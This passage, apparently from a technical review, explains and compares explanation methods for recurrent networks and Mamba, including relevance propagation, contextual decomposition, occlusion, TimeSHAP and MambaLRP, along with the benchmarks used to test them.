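If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a sum of 2, and the unit's relevance is 2, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −1. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero but absorbs a little relevance. The offset $b_j$ also absorbs a share, which is not passed on to the inputs. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, describe a variant that spreads this share evenly over the inputs. An activation function such as tanh passes relevance back unchanged.

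In the three-step example, $h_3$ starts with a relevance of 0.305. The sum inside its tanh is 0.316, of which $x_3$ contributes 0.300, so $x_3$ receives 0.290 and $h_2$ the remaining 0.015. At step 2, $h_1$ contributes 0.231 and $x_2$ contributes −0.200, so the 0.015 splits into 0.112 for $x_1$ and −0.097 for $x_2$. These relevances equal the integrated gradients to three decimal places but take only one backward pass to compute. In the latch, the later inputs are zero, so $x_1$ receives the whole 0.872.

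With $\epsilon = 0$ and no offsets, the rule is gradient times input with the slope of tanh replaced by the ratio $\tanh(z)/z$. At $z = 2$ the slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48. The ratio is the average slope between zero and $z$, so it still reflects the steep part of the curve when the unit is saturated.

A ReLU unit keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope equals the ratio of its output to its input. Relevance propagation with $\epsilon = 0$ therefore equals gradient times input if ReLU and max pooling are the only nonlinearities, as Arras and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. The equality fails for LSTMs because they use tanh and sigmoid units and multiply gates by signals.

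The ratio can also overshoot. Suppose the latch receives an input of 2 followed by fifty inputs of −0.1, which are too weak to flip it. The state settles at 0.80, where each step back multiplies the derivative by 0.54 and the relevance by 1.09, so the derivative vanishes while the relevance explodes. The first input gets a relevance of about 60, and the other fifty get about −59 in total. These scores add up to the final state of 0.80, but setting the first input to zero would change that state by only 1.7.

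### Dividing the relevance of a product

In a sum, each term has an obvious share. An LSTM also computes products $p = g \cdot s$ of a gate $g$ and a signal $s$, such as the input gate and the candidate content, and a product has no such shares. Gradient times input passes the full relevance to both factors and so counts it twice. Arras and colleagues compare four rules that conserve it:

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Shares of a relevance of 1 if $g = 0.8$, $s = -0.5$ |
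|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0 and 1 |
| Proportional | $\frac{g}{g+s}R_p$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R_p$ | 2.67 and −1.67 |
| Absolute | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R_p$ | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| Half each | $0.5\,R_p$ | $0.5\,R_p$ | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The proportional rule treats the product as a sum, so a signal of −0.79 would give shares of 80 and −79. This may be why Arras and colleagues had to raise $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.2 to keep the rule numerically stable on film reviews.

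The 2017 paper proposed assigning all the relevance to the signal, on the grounds that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. If the gate falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the product shrinks to an eighth of its previous value and receives correspondingly less relevance from the layer above.

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues support this rule with a Taylor expansion. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the sums that enter the gate and the signal. They model the relevance of the product as

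$$\hat R_p(z_g, z_s) = \mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,c$$

with a constant $c$, and expand it around a root, a point where it equals zero. The first-order terms then show how to divide the relevance. Because the sigmoid is never zero, every root has $z_s = 0$. If $\tilde z_g$ is the gate's sum at the root, the two terms are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gate:}\quad & \mathrm{sigm}'(\tilde z_g)\,\tanh(0)\,c\,(z_g - \tilde z_g) = 0\\
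\text{signal:}\quad & \mathrm{sigm}(\tilde z_g)\,\tanh'(0)\,c\,z_s = \mathrm{sigm}(\tilde z_g)\,c\,z_s
\end{aligned}
$$

The gate's term is zero at every root. At the nearest root, where $\tilde z_g = z_g$, the signal's term matches the full relevance only while tanh is nearly linear. At $z_s = 2$, it is about twice the full relevance. The expansion therefore supports giving the gate no relevance, but conservation determines how much the signal receives. With ReLU or no activation function on the signal, the expansion is exact.

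In this argument, the gate's setting is fixed, but an earlier word may matter because it set the gate. In practice, such words often still receive relevance because they also affect later candidates. For 213 word pairs like "not good" that a bidirectional LSTM classified as negative, the average relevance towards "negative" was 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word.

The rule of giving all relevance to the signal fails when a network uses an input only to control a gate. In a simple game, an agent moves left or right and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. Arras and colleagues trained a modified LSTM to predict the final reward from the sequence of moves. The network learned to count coins in its memory and to open the input gate of that counter once the agent had the moneybag. Under this rule, picking up the moneybag received no relevance. The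 proportional and half-each rules assigned relevance to it, although some relevance stayed in the gate of the first time step.

DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), faces the same problem. It compares each unit's value with its value in a second run on a baseline and passes back the differences, so saturation does not block it. The paper left its use on recurrent networks as an open question. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) extends it to gated networks by treating gates as fixed weights. But gates also differ between the two runs. If the gate is 0.9 instead of 0.5 and the signal 0.6 instead of 0.4, the product rises by 0.34:

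$$0.9 \times (0.6 - 0.4) + 0.4 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.18 + 0.16$$

Almost half of the rise comes from the gate, but the signal receives all the credit.

### Forget gates and networks built for relevance

Relevance also has to travel back through the cell state. Consider one cell, $c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + p_t$, where $p_t$ is the content written at step $t$. With all relevance going to the signal and $\epsilon = 0$, Arras and colleagues find that the content written $k$ steps before the end receives

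$$R(p_{T-k}) = \big(f_T\,f_{T-1}\cdots f_{T-k+1}\big)\;p_{T-k}\;\frac{R(c_T)}{c_T}$$

This analysis uses a simplified LSTM in which the candidate depends only on the current input. The same product of forget gates appears on the direct path of the derivative, so relevance can also fade with distance.

This fading is easier to defend than that of a plain sensitivity map, because the formula also includes the stored content. With a forget gate of 0.9, the cell retains only about 0.00003 of the content written 100 steps earlier. If nothing was written later, that remainder receives all the relevance. An early input therefore receives little relevance only when later content outweighs what is left of it.

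Arras and colleagues also designed three LSTM variants whose relevance does not fade in this way:

- The first fixes the forget gate at 1 and makes the candidate always positive, so the memory can only grow and contributions never cancel. The candidate depends only on the current input, while the input and output gates depend only on earlier cell outputs.
- The second also removes the output gate, because that gate could hide stored content and reveal it many steps later.
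- The third has no gates at all and simply adds up the candidates.

These networks can no longer erase anything from memory. Their input gates cannot react to the current word, so a gate cannot close for a word like "the". The networks need negative offsets to stop the memory from filling up. Arras and colleagues expect that the variants may need more memory cells to match a standard LSTM. The gateless version is the most limited, because its final memory is a sum over the inputs and does not depend on their order unless the inputs themselves encode position. Arras and colleagues suggest that cells could specialise in different time steps through their offsets, but in their equations the offsets are the same at every step.

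### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, split up the forward pass of an LSTM. For a chosen phrase, they write each cell output and cell state as a sum of two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The $\beta$ part comes from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ part involves at least one other word. The output layer is linear, so applying it to $\beta_T$ gives the phrase's score.

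The split has to pass through tanh and sigmoid functions, which do not preserve sums. Murdoch and colleagues add the terms inside the function one at a time, record how much each changes the result, and average over all orders. For two terms, the share of $y_1$ is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

With $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = -1$, the shares are 1.244 and −0.482, which add up to $\tanh(1) = 0.762$. Once the gates and candidates are written as sums, multiplying them gives a sum of products. Products that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and an offset, go to $\beta$. The rest go to $\gamma$, including interactions between the phrase and other words.

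How the method treats the forget gate after the phrase has ended shows what the score means:

$$\beta^f_t = \big[L(U_f\,\beta_{t-1}) + L(b_f)\big] \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$$

Here $\beta^f_t$ is the part of the old memory still credited to the phrase. It excludes the effect of later words on the gate, which goes to $\gamma$. Suppose the offset alone would set the forget gate to 0.9, but later words push it down to 0.1 and erase the memory. If we ignore the phrase's own effect on the gate, the phrase still keeps 90% of its score at each step, and the erasure appears as a negative amount in $\gamma$.

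This suits the purpose of Murdoch and colleagues' method, contextual decomposition. In "used to be my favorite", it scores "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, whereas gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion rate "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues count this against the older methods, but the methods measure different things. If "used to be" turns praise into criticism, then "favorite" pushes this prediction towards negative. Someone who wants to know which words caused the prediction needs to know that, while contextual decomposition is more useful for seeing the sentiment the network assigned to each phrase.

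The method can also measure interactions between words, which single-word scores cannot. Subtracting the scores of "not" and "good" from the score of "not good" leaves the effect of combining them. On the Stanford sentences, these interaction scores clearly separated negations of negative phrases, such as "isn't a bad film", from negations of positive ones, such as "isn't very interesting". When the same subtraction was done with occlusion scores, the two groups overlapped around zero.

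The two parts always add up exactly, but the division between them depends on conventions. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) therefore describes the method as an approximation that cannot give a word's exact effect on the prediction. Arras and colleagues suspect that it becomes inaccurate when gates are saturated. Murdoch and colleagues also leave the output gate whole because splitting it did not improve their results, so the method does not credit a word for its effect through that gate. Scoring every word takes one forward pass per word.

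### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces an input and records how much the target score falls:

$$R_t = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } x_t \text{ replaced})$$

Occlusion measures a finite change directly, so neither saturation nor vanishing gradients distort the result. In the latch, replacing $x_1$ with zero gives 0.872. Occlusion needs no access to the weights and works even when the output jumps, as in a rollout that selects words.

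Removing one input at a time can miss redundant inputs. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either word is enough for a negative classification, removing one doesn't change the classification, so both words score zero even though the classification depends on them. Removing both at once would reveal this, but a hundred-word review has 4,950 pairs to test.

The altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to subtract one number from another in sequences that also contained irrelevant numbers. Every training sequence had exactly two relevant numbers, so occluding one produces a kind of sequence that was absent from training. Arras and colleagues think this is probably why occlusion gave unreliable scores. The scores are correct for the network's behavior on the altered sequence, but that may reveal little about how it handled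 the original.

Deleting a word instead of replacing it with a zero vector leaves only real words in the input, but the sentence may become ungrammatical, and the network updates its hidden state one fewer time.

### Shapley values and TimeSHAP

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve the problem of redundant inputs. To compute them, we remove all inputs, restore them one at a time, and average each input's effect over all possible orders. Whichever of "terrible" and "awful" is restored first gets the full credit, so each gets half on average. For the earlier "not good" score, averaging over the two orders gives the same result as integrated gradients along the straight line.

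Exact Shapley values require running the network on every combination of present and absent inputs. Twenty inputs have about a million combinations, and sixty have about $10^{18}$. A common approximation, KernelSHAP, runs the network on a random sample of combinations and fits a weighted linear model to the results.

*TimeSHAP* (Bento et al., 2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks. Applied only to the latest input, KernelSHAP leaves the hidden state fixed and assigns no importance to earlier events. TimeSHAP instead replaces inputs throughout the sequence with their feature's average in the training data. It can replace a whole event, one feature across all events, or a single value. The scores add up to the difference between the output on the original sequence and the output when every input is replaced by its average.

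To keep the number of combinations manageable, TimeSHAP merges old events into one block. It works backwards from the latest event and, at each possible split, computes the exact Shapley value of everything before it:

$$w_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12\big[S(\text{old only}) - S(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac12\big[S(\text{both}) - S(\text{recent only})\big]$$

This takes only four combinations. As soon as the size of $w_{\text{old}}$ drops below a threshold, the method stops and treats the old events as a single input. If it merges the first 53 of 60 events, 256 combinations remain. But $w_{\text{old}}$ can also be small because old events cancel out. If one raises the score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the method may merge them and hide both effects.

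Bento and colleagues at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, tested TimeSHAP on their own GRU-based model for detecting account takeovers. In sequences that the model flagged as fraud, they could merge all but the most recent 10% of events, and the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average. This is better evidence that the model made little use of older events than a dark sensitivity map would be, because it comes from finite changes to the input, although the effects of older events may have cancelled out. The client's age also had notably high scores, and a separate check confirmed that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often.

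Averages can be strange replacements too. If the data mark each event as either a login or a payment, the average event might be 70% login and 30% payment. Replacing many events this way gives the network a long run of these mixed events.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to networks that make a prediction at every time step, such as those that estimate a patient's daily risk of acquiring a resistant infection. It explains each prediction using only the steps up to that point, so the computation grows with the number of predictions.

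### Relevance in Mamba

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started from gradient times input and looked for the parts of Mamba where conservation fails. They found three:

- The activation function SiLU, $y = x\,\mathrm{sigm}(x)$, adds an extra term $x^2\,\mathrm{sigm}'(x)$ to the relevance for each unit of output gradient. At $x = 2$ this makes the relevance 24% too large. The repair treats $\mathrm{sigm}(x)$ as a constant.
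- The coefficients of the state space layer depend on the input. The repair treats them as constants too, which turns the layer into one with fixed coefficients, where gradient times input already conserves relevance.
- Each block multiplies the output of the state space layer by a gate, which doubles the relevance. The repair treats half of the product as a constant, so each branch receives half.

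After these changes, ordinary gradient-times-input gives the new scores in one forward and one backward pass. On Mamba-130M, this took 0.03 seconds per text, compared with about one second for integrated gradients with 30 steps. The scores sum approximately to the output, and the gap comes mainly from offsets.

To compare methods, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed inputs step by step, starting once with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the target score. Higher is better. These are the results for Mamba-2.8B on two text tasks and for an image version of Mamba. MambaAttr is an earlier method that treats Mamba's computation as a form of attention:

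| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| MambaAttr | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| Relevance propagation without the repairs | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

Repairing the state space layer matters most. Leaving out this repair lowered the result by 71% on film reviews and 97% on images, compared with about 15% for the gate's repair and 2% for SiLU's.

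Conservation alone does not explain the gains. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried giving all the gate's relevance to the state space branch, which conserves relevance just as well as giving half to each. The results were 20 to 24% lower than with half each, and lower even than with the doubling left in place. For LSTMs, by contrast, the usual choice is to give the gate no relevance. The Taylor argument for that choice relies on a sigmoid never being zero, which may explain the difference. Mamba's gate uses SiLU, which is zero at zero and can exceed 1, so the gate can also make the product zero and behaves more like a second signal.

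Treating the state space coefficients as constants causes a problem similar to the one in the moneybag game. If a token makes the layer erase its memory, the token gets credit only for the content it adds, not for the erasure. The same would apply to Mamba-2, which, according to *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), multiplies its state at each step by an input-dependent factor between 0 and 1. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say their rules also suit other models with similar components, including Mamba-2 and RWKV, but they did not test either.

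They also used the scores to examine how far back Mamba-130M draws on its context. When it continued documents of up to 8,192 tokens, most of the ten most relevant tokens were among the last few, but some were spread throughout the document. For instance, the model drew on dates much earlier in the text when it completed an album's release date as 1972. This is compatible with the strong preference for recent tokens that Wang, Cai and colleagues measured, since a model with that preference can still use some distant tokens.

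In another test, a model had to find a passkey, 6300, in a long text that also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". It produced the right number, but the relevance was on the room number, not on the sentence that stated the passkey. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the model gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Changing the room number and running the model again would test this directly.

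## Tests that compare the methods

A heatmap can look sensible and still be wrong about the network, so comparing explanation methods requires independent evidence of which inputs matter. Some tests use a task whose rule determines how much each input should count. Others change the input and run the network again. Several of the best-known tests are designed in ways that favour one method over another.

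### Arithmetic with known answers

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. Each time step has two slots, one with a number and one with a zero. Exactly two time steps have their number in the second slot, and these are the numbers to add or subtract. Numbers in the first slot are irrelevant. In the subtraction task, the sequence (0.7, 0), (0, 0.8), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.6) has the answer 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An explanation should give 0.8 to the second step, −0.6 to the fourth and 0 to the other two.

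The comparison used 50 trained LSTMs per task, each with a single memory cell. The training sequences had 4 to 10 steps, and the 2,500 test sequences had 13 or 14. The mean squared error on the test sequences was below 0.0001, so bad scores are unlikely to come from networks that had not learned the task.

Four methods were almost perfect on addition: gradient times input, occlusion, contextual decomposition, and relevance propagation with all relevance going to the signal. Their results differed on subtraction. The table shows how closely the scores followed each of the two numbers, and how much of the total score (ignoring signs) fell on the two steps containing those numbers. A perfect method would have 100%, −100% and 100%.

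| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share on the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |
| Relevance propagation, half each | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
| Relevance propagation, proportional | 3.1% | −8.4% | 15.0% |

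The proportional rule did no better than spreading the scores evenly over all 13 or 14 steps, which would put about 15% on the two steps that count. The weaker methods' results also varied a lot between networks. The standard deviation across the 50 LSTMs was 19 points for occlusion's second correlation and 39 points for contextual decomposition's first.

The test suits gradient times input because the answer is a linear function of the two numbers. A network that computes $n_a - n_b$ accurately has derivatives close to 1 and −1, and multiplying them by the numbers gives the expected scores, $n_a$ and $-n_b$. The network has to carry the first number through the sequence undistorted, so it cannot keep that number in a saturated unit. Gradient times input fails when the unit saturates, as it does in the latch.

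The plain squared gradient cannot do well in this test. Its ideal scores are 1 and 1 whatever numbers the sequence contains, so they cannot correlate with those numbers. Arras and colleagues left it out of their results because it performed poorly, but the poor performance follows from using a derivative, which measures sensitivity, to estimate a contribution.

The missing number that Arras and colleagues blame cannot fully explain occlusion's failure. About three quarters of occlusion's total score fell on the irrelevant steps, and occluding one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. The range of the numbers may matter more. In the subtraction task, all numbers were between 0.5 and 1, so a zero in both slots was far from anything in training. In the addition task, the numbers could be negative or positive, and zero was in the middle of their range. The two tasks therefore differ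 in more than whether order matters, the difference Arras and colleagues emphasise.

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, however, Arras and colleagues report that relevance propagation scores worse when the LSTM has more memory cells, and that this can happen even on addition if all the numbers are positive. They suspect that larger LSTMs partly store the numbers in their gates, to which this rule gives no relevance. They regard the test as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a method will work on a complex task.

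### Deleting words from film reviews

For a more realistic test, Arras and colleagues used Li and colleagues' bidirectional LSTM, which sorts film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. They scored every word in 1,849 test sentences for the true class. From correctly classified sentences, they deleted the one, two or three highest-scoring words and measured how far the accuracy fell. From misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scoring words, which should count most against the true class, and measured how far the accuracy rose.

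They then rescaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and deletion according to occlusion scores 100:

| Method | Deleting the highest-scored words | Deleting the lowest-scored words |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, change in class score | 96 | 50 |
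| Occlusion, change in class probability | 100 | 100 |

The scale favours occlusion because the test nearly repeats occlusion's own calculation, with accuracy in place of probability. This makes occlusion's ranking hard to beat, at least for the first deleted word. Its score of 100 is therefore a reference point, not evidence that it gives the best explanations. The test does show that relevance propagation and contextual decomposition find words whose removal affects accuracy about as much, although neither method tries removing words. The standard deviations were up to 16 points, so the scores of 92, 96 and 97 are not clearly different.

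The last two rows of the table both use occlusion and differ only in the target, yet the second column drops from 100 to 50. Removing a word that supports a rival class can be enough to correct a misclassified sentence, but the score of the true class does not reflect such words. Relevance propagation also explains the class score, and at 49 it did about as well as occlusion with that target. Its gap to 100 may therefore be due more to the choice of target than to the method itself.

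The squared gradient has no sign, so a word that is strong evidence against the true class can have as large a value as a word that is evidence for it. The smallest values tend to belong to words such as "the", and deleting those corrects few mistakes. This explains why the squared gradient did worse than random deletion in the second column.

Redundant words can change the ranking of methods as more words are deleted. Suppose a network gives a review a probability of 0.95 of being negative. "Terrible" and "awful" together account for 0.6 of this, but either word alone is enough to supply the full 0.6, and "slow" adds 0.05. Occlusion ranks "slow" first, since removing either of the other two words alone changes nothing. Shapley values rank "terrible" and "awful" first, with 0.3 each:

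| Words deleted | Probability after occlusion's choice | Probability after the Shapley choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Occlusion performs best if the test stops after deleting one word, but Shapley values are clearly best after two. A test that deletes at most three words therefore provides little evidence about methods meant to handle redundancy.

Deleting words also leaves broken sentences, and the network may react to these in unusual ways. Arras and colleagues got similar results when they set the word vectors to zero instead, but the network had not seen such gaps in training either.

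### Mixed documents and verb agreement

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (2018), Poerner, Roth and Schütze designed two tests that keep every sentence intact. In the first, they shuffled the sentences of a collection of documents, joined them ten at a time, and had a network classify each mixture. If the network classifies a mixture as electronics, the word that the explanation method scores highest for that class should come from a document about electronics. The method's result is the percentage of mixtures for which the top word comes from a document of the predicted class.

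The second test uses subject-verb agreement. A network reads the start of a sentence, such as "the link provided by the editor above", and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. The highest-scored word should be the subject, "link". Because the subject can be many words away from the verb, this test is a better check of long-range influence.

As a third comparison, they used a set of 188 newsgroup posts in which a person had marked the relevant words. These are the results for the LSTMs:

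| Method | Mixed newsgroup posts | Words marked by a person | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 25% | 7% | 63% |
| Gradient times input | 59% | 14% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients times input | 60% | 21% | 78% |
| Occlusion of one word | 60% | 19% | 86% |
| Direct path through the forget gates | 77% | 72% | 86% |
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 79% | 74% | 86% |
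| LIMSSE | 83% | 76% | 67% |
| Random word | 22% | 6% | 27% |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 66% |

The plain gradient identified the subject 63% of the time, compared with 27% for a random word and slightly more than 63% for a rule that always picks the last word before the verb. A map that only favours recent inputs could therefore do as well as the plain gradient. On the other two tests, the plain gradient was close to chance.

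These failures are specific to the architecture, so a method that works on convolutional networks may still fail on LSTMs. The plain gradient scored 79% on mixed posts and 74% on the marked words for a convolutional network trained on the same newsgroups. Gradient times input scored 79% on mixed posts and 80% on the marked words for a GRU, much better than for the LSTM.

Poerner and colleagues expected integrated gradients to improve the LSTM results because they assumed that the gradient had failed due to saturation in the cell state. On the mixed posts, integrated gradients improved the result by one point. They used 50 steps along the path and suggest that finer steps may be necessary, as they were for the LSTM translation system of Sundararajan and colleagues. They only assumed that saturation was the cause, so the gradient may also have failed for a different reason.

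The row for the direct path comes from an older decomposition method, which takes what each time step adds to the cell state and multiplies it by the later forget gates. The method nearly matched relevance propagation even though it ignores every route through the gates, so the direct path may have carried most of the information that mattered in these particular LSTMs. Poerner and colleagues advise against it because it misses the other routes. It also did worse than relevance propagation on the GRU.

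LIMSSE, introduced in the same paper, runs the network on 3,000 random snippets of the text and fits a linear model to the results. It was the best method for mixed posts but only about as good as the last-word rule for verbs. Each snippet has at most six words, so LIMSSE cannot detect a link between a subject and a verb that are too far apart to fit in one snippet.

The results also depended on how words were removed. On the LSTM, replacing a word with zeros found the subject in 86% of cases, and deleting it did so in 79%, probably because deletion disturbs the syntax more. Replacing seven neighbouring words at once reduced the figure to 63%. On mixed posts, where several words in a sentence often point to the same topic, removing seven neighbouring words instead of one raised the score from 60% to 74%.

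The answers that the tests treat as correct are also imperfect. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is as good a clue that the verb is plural as the subject, "events". A positive review may contain a negative sentence. A person may also fail to mark a word that is good evidence of the topic, such as the surname Kolstad, which occurs 13 times in the newsgroups, 11 of them in posts about electronics. Poerner and colleagues argue that these errors affect all methods alike, so comparisons between methods remain valid even if the absolute percentages do not mean much. A more serious limitation is that the tests score only the top word, so a map with the right word on top gets full credit even if the rest of it is wrong.

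### A benchmark for time series

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) extended their earlier test, which hid boxes in noise, to 70 artificial data sets. Each example has 50 features over 50 time steps. The informative cells form a large or small box, cover a few features for most of the time steps, or cover most features for a short period. Seven kinds of random process provide the background.

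"Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions" compares ten explanation methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values. It applies them to an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the time axis. It reports results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy, which avoids the main problem of a 2019 test, where some maps came from networks that had learned almost nothing.

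Ismail and colleagues also tried to improve on the usual deletion measure. Scores often fall roughly exponentially from the top of the ranking, so deleting the top 10% of cells can remove nearly all of one map's total score and much less of another's. They therefore deleted however many cells made up a given share of the total score. They replaced the deleted cells with fresh background noise to keep the altered examples similar to the training data. Each new value is realistic by itself, but no training example contained a box with holes in it, so the altered example as a whole can still be unlike the training data.

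For the LSTM, deleting cells in the order given by any of the methods reduced accuracy about as much as deleting them in random order. Ismail and colleagues conclude that LSTMs are very hard to interpret with any of these methods. The result may be partly due to the data, because the large boxes are highly redundant. Suppose a box raises 875 of the 2,500 cells by 1, and a network adds up all the cells. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, this network would still classify about 96% of examples correctly after 90% of the box was deleted. Good and bad rankings then produce similar accuracy curves until very little of the box is left. The small boxes, which cover less than 10% of the cells, are a more demanding test.

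They also compared the maps with the known positions of the informative cells. Precision is the share of the high scores that fall on informative cells, and recall is the share of the informative cells that get high scores. The architecture affected both measures more than the choice of method did. The methods that caused the steepest fall in accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall, so the two tests can give contradictory results. Neither test is clearly right. A network may need only part of a box of informative cells, and a correct map of that network would have low recall.

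Another approach, which Ismail and colleagues attribute to Hooker and colleagues, is to delete the inputs and retrain the network from scratch, so that it is trained on altered inputs like those it is tested on. But this measures how much information about the label a new network can get from the remaining inputs, which may differ from the information the original network used.

### Rescaling by time step

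Most methods in the benchmark found the right time steps but not the right features within them. If one feature at a time step had a high score, almost all the others at that step did too. Ismail and colleagues do not explain mathematically why this happens.

The chain of Jacobians suggests a partial explanation for recurrent networks. In an Elman network with one hidden unit, the derivatives for all the features at step $t$ are

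$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_t}\,(1-h_t^2)\,W$$

Everything except $W$ is a single number that applies to the whole time step, and $W$ is the same at every step. The map can therefore show that steps 20 to 30 matter and that features 5 to 10 matter, but not that feature 5 matters early in the sequence and feature 10 matters late. Adding hidden units relaxes this restriction, but the time step still has a common influence on all features.

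To separate time from features, Ismail and colleagues propose temporal saliency rescaling. It first sets all the features at one time step to zero, computes a new map, and adds up how much the map has changed:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{s,i}\big|R_{s,i}(x) - R_{s,i}(x \text{ with step } t \text{ set to zero})\big|$$

Here $R_{s,i}$ is the score of feature $i$ at step $s$. For time steps where $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, the method does the same with individual features. The final score of a cell is the product of its time score and its feature score.

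The published scores for this method come from the convolutional network. On that network, the method raised the plain gradient's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a box in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving box. The improved scores are still low on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other architectures, Ismail and colleagues judge from example maps that the method helps, except with SmoothGrad and one other method that adds noise.

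The formula measures changes in the map rather than in the output, a weakness that their data do not show. In a linear network, such as a single state space layer with fixed coefficients, the gradient is the same for every input. Setting a time step to zero therefore leaves the gradient map unchanged, and every rescaled score is zero. When combined with the plain gradient, the method responds to the network's nonlinearity and can miss an input whose effect is large but linear.

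The method also takes a lot of computation. A series with 50 time steps and 50 features can require up to 2,550 maps if every time step reaches the threshold. A faster version scores each time step and each feature once, which takes 100 maps. But it multiplies one profile over time by one profile over features, so it has the same restriction as the one-unit network.

### Agents that play video games

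Researchers can also test the methods on networks that play video games, by changing the game and seeing how the network responds. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games such as Pong and Breakout. Each agent has convolutional layers that process the current frame, followed by an LSTM with 256 units that provides memory.

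Their method blurs a small region of the frame around position $(i,j)$ and measures how much the agent's action scores change:

$$R(t,i,j) = \tfrac12\,\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2$$

The vector $\pi_u$ contains the scores of all possible actions before they are converted into probabilities, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the blur. Because the formula uses these scores, a blur that raises all of them equally produces a bright spot, even though the agent would choose as before.

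Greydanus and colleagues compare their blur-based maps with gradient maps of the same frames and judge the gradient maps to be generally poor. They argue that the gradient can point towards images that look nothing like a game, while a blur is a meaningful change. They compared the maps by eye, without a numerical score, so the comparison shows which maps are easier to read but not which are more faithful.

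The blur affects only the current frame, so the hidden state from the previous step is the same in both runs and is effectively held fixed. The paper does not specify how the hidden state was treated for the gradient maps. This treatment makes no difference to the map of the current frame, since the incoming state depends only on earlier frames. But a gradient map could also include those earlier frames, which the blur map cannot.

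While Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent was preparing its winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. They infer that the agent exploits the game's predictability and needs to pay little attention to the ball. But the LSTM may also have already stored the ball's position and speed from earlier frames. Blurring the ball in one frame would then change little, even if the agent relied on the ball's path. Blurring it in the last ten frames as well would help to distinguish the two explanations.

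The paper tests the memory separately by shrinking the LSTM's cell state by 1% and measuring the change in the action scores. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. The paper notes that the agent might be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Shrinking the cell state uniformly also does not show which earlier frames the memory depends on.

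In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues knew what the maps should highlight. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's move. For a control group, the extra pixels were random. Both groups played equally well, but the blur maps highlighted the extra pixels only for the agents that could cheat. When 31 students watched a cheating Breakout agent and a control agent, 36% said the control agent had the more robust strategy, and this rose to 58% after they saw the maps. This is good evidence that blur maps can expose a shortcut in the current frame. Greydanus and colleagues did not report the same test for gradient maps, so it does not help to rank the two methods.

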